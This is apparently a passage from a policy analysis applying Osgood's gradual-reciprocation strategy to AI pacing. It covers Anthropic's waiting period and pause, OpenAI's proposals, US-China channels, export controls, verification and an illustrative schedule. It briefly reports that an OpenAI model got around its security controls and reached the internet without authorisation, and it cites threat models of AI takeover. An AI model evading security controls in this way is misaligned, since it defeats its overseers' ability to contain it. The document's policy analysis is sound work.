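The effect of a waiting period also depends on how quickly one generation of models follows another. The table gives the number of days from one model to the next, assuming that each new model takes a fixed time to build with the help of the previous one and that no work on it happens during the wait.

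| Time to build without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 | 270 |
| 30 days | 44 | 120 |
| 7 days | 21 | 97 |

At a pace of two models a year, a 14-day wait lengthens the interval between models by only 8 percent. If AI could build its successor in a week, the same wait would triple the interval. A company that waits 14 days each time can go through at most 26 generations a year, compared with four under a 90-day rule. Twenty-six is still far too many for people to study each model before it helps to build the next. In practice the wait would have a smaller effect, because researchers could keep working with the older model in the meantime.

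Amodei cited competition as his reason for going no further alone. He wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a few months means three, a six-week delay uses up almost half of a company's lead over its nearest American rival, and a 90-day wait would use up all of it.

Häggström rejected the excuse, holding that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He wants Anthropic to stop altogether and tell the public why, which resembles what Horowitz called unilateral disarmament more than Osgood's method. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) defended Amodei with an illustration. If someone thinks a good outcome is about 80 percent likely when their own company moves fast, and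 only 60 percent likely when another does, stopping alone is a bad bet. The argument depends on the two percentages, and people at every company have a motive to believe their own company is safer.

Another commenter asked whether the delay was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a generation of models and might be using its computers for later stages of training anyway, in which case the six weeks would set it back very little. Outsiders cannot easily rule this out, but METR's team might be able to, and employees would have a reason to speak up if the public claim were false. The transfer of senior staff is better evidence of sacrifice, because a company that meant to race would want those people working on capabilities.

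Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, and investors may have been relieved that the delay was short, but the rise does not support the idea that the steps were expensive.

### What OpenAI said and did

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

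They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

The essay was a proposal for joint rules, whereas Anthropic had announced things it would do alone. OpenAI did slow down that autumn, but mostly for reasons of its own:

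| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI said | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | It would match Anthropic on evaluators | Signed with four assessors on 16 November, on terms that Mowshowitz judged weaker |
| September | Pausing had "a real competitive cost" | Paused training and testing of its most capable models after one got around its security controls |
| Late November | Companies should share a measure of capability | Published its own models' perplexity scores |
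| 30 November | Companies should agree on limits | Set no first limit |

The perplexity scores are the clearest voluntary act in the table that could help rivals trust each other. They give competitors a measure of OpenAI's progress, and any company could respond by publishing its own scores. But OpenAI proposed the scores before Amodei's November essay, so they were a separate initiative rather than a reply to the waiting period.

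Google's position was less clear. Hassabis had endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan in September, but on 29 November, the day before the second essay, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's recent gains to self-improvement, the same process Anthropic had just decided to slow.

Five days after the November essay, no competitor was known to have adopted a waiting period or delayed a model in response. That is too short a time to judge, since Osgood expected replies to build up slowly and OpenAI had taken two months to act on its promise about evaluators.

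### Beijing

The last step of Amodei's plan requires China's participation, and he said that Chinese developers limit how much American companies can slow down. He wrote in September that if democracies slowed by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. Berkowitz observed that weekend that nobody in China was having a comparable moment of doubt.

In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomed steps that the White House had taken, when it hosted a Chinese state visit in September, to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. He describes a channel that the governments were setting up, but the footnote does not show that anyone had used it or that officials had met to discuss AI since the visit. The 1963 hotline was carrying messages ten weeks after the American and Soviet governments signed the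 memorandum.

Such a channel requires little of either country and does not slow anything down. It could still reduce the harm from noise, because a government that sees a dangerous AI system spreading could ask whether the other side had released it on purpose. Neither the hotline nor the cooperation was a response to Anthropic, and a company cannot commit its government to anything.

### Anthropic's steps and Osgood's rules

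Anthropic followed several parts of GRIT fairly closely. It made its steps public, presented them as part of a declared policy, stayed near the frontier, and carried out its September promise within five weeks. The November steps were larger than the September one and came after rivals had made encouraging statements.

In Osgood's method, the other side's reply decides the next step, but Amodei did not tie the size of Anthropic's steps to those replies. He said that Anthropic would extend the delay if its own safety work went badly. He also said the waiting period might grow, but not that a matching act by OpenAI would lengthen it. A rival thinking of matching the 14 days therefore cannot know whether Anthropic would then go to 30.

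Osgood wanted the initiator to ask for some reply and leave its form open. Amodei instead asked governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's steps, and then asked Congress for a law covering every frontier developer. That approach makes sense if voluntary replies are likely to be weak, and Anthropic would have to obey the law too. But it gives rivals less credit for moving on their own and lets a sceptic such as Sacks treat the voluntary steps as lobbying.

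Like Osgood, Amodei expects rivals to imitate voluntarily, but for a different reason. He calls the process a "race to the top". He asks recruits who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Osgood wanted to change what a rival believed about the initiator, while the race to the top relies on rivals' fear of losing staff and requires no trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that a company has to stay near the front to have this influence, so it also draws others into a faster race. Amodei conceded that being ahead speeds up the field.

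Osgood also warned against mixing conciliation with threats. Anthropic made no threats towards its American competitors. But Amodei called for coordination with China while supporting three bills to tighten controls on chips, and in the summer he had called for a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He can defend this combination because the controls preserve the lead that he proposes to use for caution. Still, an official in Beijing would have good reason to think that the restraint was meant for Anthropic's American competitors.

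Some of the steps are also harder to check than others. Anyone can see whether Anthropic has released a new model, but only people inside the company can tell whether it is using a finished model for research during the 14 days, or what its computers were doing in December. The evaluators therefore matter more to the later steps than they seemed to in September, when they were the whole offer.

OpenAI's September pause lacked these features. Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. By its account, OpenAI gave up a lot by pausing, and it may have given up more than Anthropic will with a 14-day wait. But OpenAI paused because its security had failed, not to draw a reply from other companies. Competitors learned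 that it would stop after an incident, but not whether it would slow down without one if others did the same.

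## Whether small unilateral steps could slow the AI race between the United States and China

Anthropic aimed its steps mostly at other American companies, but a slowdown inside the United States could last only as long as the American lead over China. In September 2026, worry about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for President Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two governments agreed to set up an AI safety channel and to keep working on tariff cuts, but neither promised to slow down (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). A week earlier, *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026) had said that the two countries were not ready to slow down but had much to discuss.

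### Pause first, or only together

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to move first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the group on 1 December, Lifland (2026) recommended pausing AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time and "signal seriousness to China", then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed set on racing regardless, the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing and try to slow China down. The group had been less sure in August, when some members thought aggressive pacing should clearly start at once and others expected little benefit from it.

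Amodei wrote on X on 6 December that the American industry should not pause unless China did too. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reported that he put the chances of China joining a global pause at "very low" but thought one was worth trying for. He considered it more realistic for democracies to hold China back while the Chinese government limits AI out of concern that it could threaten the Party's power. According to the Korean news site iNews24, he wanted to hold China back with export controls on chips, a crackdown on distillation and better security at AI laboratories.

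Much of this disagreement is about how much time safety researchers need. Amodei expects an extra year or two to make a large difference, and he wants to protect the American lead because it can provide part of that time. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and no American lead is that long. Only an agreement with China could provide the time, so it makes sense to give up some of the lead to get one. In August, the AI Futures Project gave illustrative numbers in which racing at full speed carried a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and careful American rules could cut that to about 40 percent while the country stayed ahead of China. Anyone who believed those numbers would give up a lot for an agreement that could cut the risk further.

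The group also argued that China might follow an American slowdown because it wants AI to be safe too. Even if China did not follow at first, it might later, and by then American officials would know how to run a slowdown.

The weakest part of the case for pausing first is the assumption that the other side will see the pause as goodwill. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests for almost 19 months, and Reagan treated the halt as a sign that the Soviet Union had finished its programme. A Chinese official could similarly dismiss an American pause as easy for the country that is ahead.

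### Threats, reassurance and a treaty

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and coauthor Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual one. If they are right that China would refuse permanent second place, Amodei's plan also has a problem, because it depends on keeping China behind.

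Their remedy breaks Osgood's rule against mixing conciliation with threats. Threats sometimes produce agreements, but this one would work only if China believed the throttling would end once it signed. That promise would be hard to make believable, because the United States has reasons besides AI safety to limit China's technology.

China may also fear what the winner of the race would do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses "restraint" to mean a promise about how the United States would use AI, however fast it develops the technology. The United States would commit never to threaten another country's survival, even if its AI made that easy. Patell and Guest worry that a rival expecting such a threat might attack before the United States became too strong.

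They doubt that an ordinary sacrifice would make the promise believable. A government on its way to overwhelming power would gladly make a fixed sacrifice to keep its rivals calm, whether or not it meant to respect them later. Its aims could also change as its power grew or as new officials took over.

A small change to Kydd's model of trust shows how much harder it is to signal good faith when AI dominance makes cheating more rewarding. In the original model, an exploiter who cheats a trusting rival in the final round gets 3 points, compared with 1 for racing. If AI dominance raises the 3 to 11, the exploiter gains 10 points by cheating instead of 2, so the first step must be five times as large to deter copying. At a trust level of 0.2, the step must be worth more than twice the original final settlement, but a peaceful government would risk at most two thirds of that settlement. Trust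 must already be above 0.4 for any step to be both large enough to deter an exploiter and small enough for a peaceful government to risk.

Patell and Guest see more promise in arrangements that change what the United States could gain by breaking its word. The United States could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it did so, or build AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Nobody can yet make AI refuse reliably, and China would also have to be sure that the United States had no secret systems without this restriction. Patell and Guest still think several imperfect measures together might be enough to reassure China. A rival needs less reassurance if it doubts that AI can bring dominance.

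In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would rely on inspection instead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The withdrawal clause uses the "extraordinary events" wording of the 1963 test-ban treaty but requires twelve months' notice instead of three.

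They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They accept that there is no political will for the treaty, so they also sketch a hypothetical staged path to it, beginning with joint declarations, secure communication channels and exchanges of data. These stages resemble Osgood's steps, but the two governments would take most of them together, so each could still wait for the other to agree, which was the deadlock Osgood wanted to break.

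### What a rival can see

The Soviet Union could check Kennedy's pledge from a distance by using aircraft to collect debris from nuclear tests. AI also leaves traces, but they reveal less. Scher and colleagues explain that satellites can pick out large data centres by their size, heat, substations and power lines. One H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. A government can therefore estimate how much computing capacity its rival has.

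It is hard to tell from orbit what a data centre's chips are doing, because the site looks much the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a new model. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about four times as much computing, which would be roughly half a day on the same chips. Much larger runs take longer, but a secret one could still be hidden among legitimate work.

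Outsiders have even more trouble seeing how researchers use a finished model inside a company. Staff at METR, an American nonprofit, can check whether Anthropic keeps to its 14-day wait, but a Chinese official would have to trust METR, whose published findings Anthropic can partly censor. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against a foreign state, so Chinese intelligence may know more than American officials would like. This could make American promises easier for Beijing to check than Chinese promises are for Washington, though no government would leave its laboratories insecure just to help a rival verify its promises.

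Like an underground nuclear test, a training run is hard to observe from outside. The United States and the Soviet Union reached their 1963 test ban treaty by leaving out underground tests. Governments could similarly limit only what outsiders can see, such as new data centres or public releases. But the dangers that worry Amodei and Lifland come largely from what happens inside the companies.

### Whether a step can be taken back

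A pause in training is easy to reverse because the chips, data and staff remain in place. The AI Futures Project relies on this when it says that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. Kennedy had less flexibility because he had no series of atmospheric nuclear tests ready.

The lost time is harder to recover. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, treats it as a fundamental question whether AI that builds its own successors without human help would give the first country to have it a decisive lead or would take effect gradually. The United States could probably make up a two-month delay if the effects are gradual, but the delay could settle the race if the first country gains a decisive lead.

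Osgood's first rule, to keep the power to retaliate, still offers some protection here because both countries have nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest point out that AI would bring real dominance only if it could make a retaliatory attack bearable, which would be technically very demanding. A country that falls a few weeks behind in AI keeps its nuclear deterrent unless AI has already undermined it.

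A step that is easy to reverse is also less convincing, which is partly why Gorbachev's test halt impressed Western governments less than his troop cuts. A long AI pause carries another danger that the AI Futures Project calls "dry tinder". Companies would keep accumulating chips that they could not use for development, so AI could advance very quickly if the agreement collapsed.

### How large the lead is

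In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that American models were 4 to 8 months ahead of Chinese ones in capability. It also estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese progress would slow without new American models to learn from. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and use algorithms that Americans discovered.

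These two estimates imply how much of its lead the United States would lose by pausing. If China needs 12 months to close a 6-month gap, it gains half a month for each month the United States pauses, assuming a steady rate. A three-month pause would then reduce the lead from 6 months to 4.5, instead of the 3 that simple subtraction gives. This effect was absent in 1963, because the Soviet Union could make progress without American tests.

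The gap in computing power is larger. Rhodium Group compared the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, and projected the ratio under two American policies:

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals that let Chinese firms rent American computing power | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
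| Strict enforcement of export controls | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

This advantage gives the United States some room to slow down without stopping. One AI Futures Project proposal would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving at most 30 percent for research and training. If the advantage is 7 to 1, that 30 percent would still be about twice Chinese firms' total computing power. If it is 3 to 1, it would be slightly less than their total. The comparison is rough, because several competing companies share the American total and Chinese firms also serve customers.

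In early 1963 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, and pausing nuclear tests did not reduce that number, so Kennedy's pledge gave up almost nothing for a year. A lead in AI is measured in months of progress, and a real pause would start using it up on the first day.

### A company's promise and a state's

Kennedy could order American nuclear tests, so his promise bound the country for as long as he kept it, but Amodei can bind only Anthropic. A Chinese leader who took the company's steps seriously would still have to consider what OpenAI, Google and SpaceX might do, and whether the American government might seize the results.

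Chinese observers may not distinguish American companies from the American government. AlphaGo, a program from the British-based company DeepMind, beat the best human players of the board game Go. According to research by Xiao that Patell and Guest cite, Chinese military researchers reacted by treating DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power, because Google owned the company.

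Recent events give them more reason to think so. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described reports in June 2026 that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. That month the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to end all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models.

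If Beijing does see the company as part of the state, it might give Washington some credit for Anthropic's restraint. It is more likely to conclude that a government able to issue such an order could also order a slowdown and has chosen not to. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai noted that, by Anthropic's account, a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a joint one. One of its headings refers to "Anthropic's Early Construction of an AI Safety Narrative", which suggests the writer saw the proposal partly as public relations.

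A step by the American government that applied to every frontier company would avoid most of these difficulties. Companies can still help by showing that a measure is practical before officials adopt it, as Anthropic is trying to do with its waiting period.

### Restraint combined with export controls

Chip controls protect the lead that Amodei wants to use to develop AI more cautiously. Mowshowitz agreed with him that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Anthropic has also attributed part of the democracies' lead in computing power to export controls.

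A slowdown combined with such controls looks far from generous to Beijing. According to Rhodium Group, strict enforcement would give the United States 12 times China's computing power in 2027 instead of 6 times. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay major advances by only a few weeks. An American government that wanted to lock in its dominance could offer the same package, so Beijing could learn little about American motives from the offer.

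The timing of official measures has made this worse. Days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen in November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting American computing power in overseas data centres. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, had already warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. Thorbecke wanted both governments to keep the talks separate from their economic competition.

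Under Osgood's proposal, governments could keep their defences while making friendly gestures. Kennedy continued building missiles in 1963, and the Soviet Union still reciprocated his gestures. But those missiles did not stop Soviet engineers from building their own, whereas chip controls are meant to limit what China can build. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argues that tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to do without American chips. Nvidia profits from selling those chips, but if Huang is right, the controls would sacrifice goodwill for a temporary gain.

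Washington could keep its existing export controls during a series of conciliatory steps without announcing new ones, which would be roughly like keeping the troops in Germany without sending more. It could also relax a control as one of the steps. The wheat sale of October 1963 was a similar concession, but relaxing chip controls would be riskier because Chinese companies could use the chips to train frontier models, whereas the Soviet Union could not use wheat to build warheads.

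### Delays with other causes

A rival can confuse restraint with an ordinary delay. Outsiders could not tell how much of Anthropic's six-week postponement was a sacrifice. Lifland's group estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though they thought this was slightly too low. The 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. Nobody in Beijing could detect changes that small from model release dates.

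Washington would have the same trouble interpreting China. If Chinese companies released fewer large models in 2027, the cause could be caution, a shortage of chips or government fear of losing control of information. Amodei is counting on that fear to slow China down. It might, but that would not show that China would respond to American restraint. Tighter export controls would make a voluntary Chinese slowdown harder to recognise.

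Osgood advised announcing each step ahead of time, with its date and purpose, which removes some of the confusion. It also helps to choose actions that are unlikely to have any cause but restraint. A chip shortage can delay a training run, but it does not lead a government to publish a list of its data centres or invite foreign inspectors.

### One possible schedule

The following schedule illustrates how an American government could apply Osgood's rules. Neither government has proposed it. The president announces all five steps and their dates at the start and invites China to respond however it likes.

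| Month | American step | How China could check it | What would count as a reply | What would end the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish the location and power use of every data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 or more H100 chips | Satellite images of buildings and power lines | A Chinese list, even an incomplete one | Sabotage of a listed site |
| 3 | Report serious AI incidents to China through the new channel within three days | Compare the reports with what companies and researchers publish | A Chinese report, or help in tracing an incident | Use of a report to mount an attack |
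| 5 | Give 30 days' notice of every training run above a stated size | Compare the notices with the models that appear later | Chinese notices, or published safety tests | Proof that China used the notices to steal a model |
| 7 | Make every American frontier company wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research | Published reports from evaluators, and interviews with them | A waiting period, compulsory safety tests, or a visit to a Chinese laboratory | An American lead of less than four months |
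| 10 | Stop all training runs above the stated size for 30 days | Inspectors from a third country at the largest data centres | A similar stop, or an invitation to inspect a Chinese site | A Chinese crash programme during the 30 days |

The first three steps resemble the early stages in Scher and colleagues' plan and would barely shorten the American lead. On Lifland's estimates, the 14-day wait would shorten it by two to four weeks. The 30-day stop would shorten it by at most a month. Even if China did not reciprocate, a six-month lead would shrink only to about four months. If the lead is only four months, the same steps would halve it, so they would have to be smaller.

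If China took a step of similar weight, the next stop could last 60 days. If it took a smaller one, the United States would repeat the 30-day stop. If China did nothing for a year, the United States would end the stops but continue the reports, notices and waiting period. The one-year limit is a guess, because Osgood gave no figure.

The conditions for ending the series could sound like threats if the president listed them in the opening speech. Officials could instead explain them privately through the AI channel, which would also follow Bidgood and Revill's advice to talk before announcing. The Institute for Progress has recommended using the two countries' AI talks to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. That work could run alongside the first steps and would be useful even if the later steps never happened.

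A rival planning to exploit the United States could copy the first three steps without giving up much, so Washington would learn about China's intentions mainly from how it responded to the last two, which come late. In this schedule the first real halt comes after ten months, which is longer than the American lead over China is thought to be. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, observe that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with the speed of AI. Osgood expected trust to build over a long series of small acts, but the United States and China may have time for only a few.
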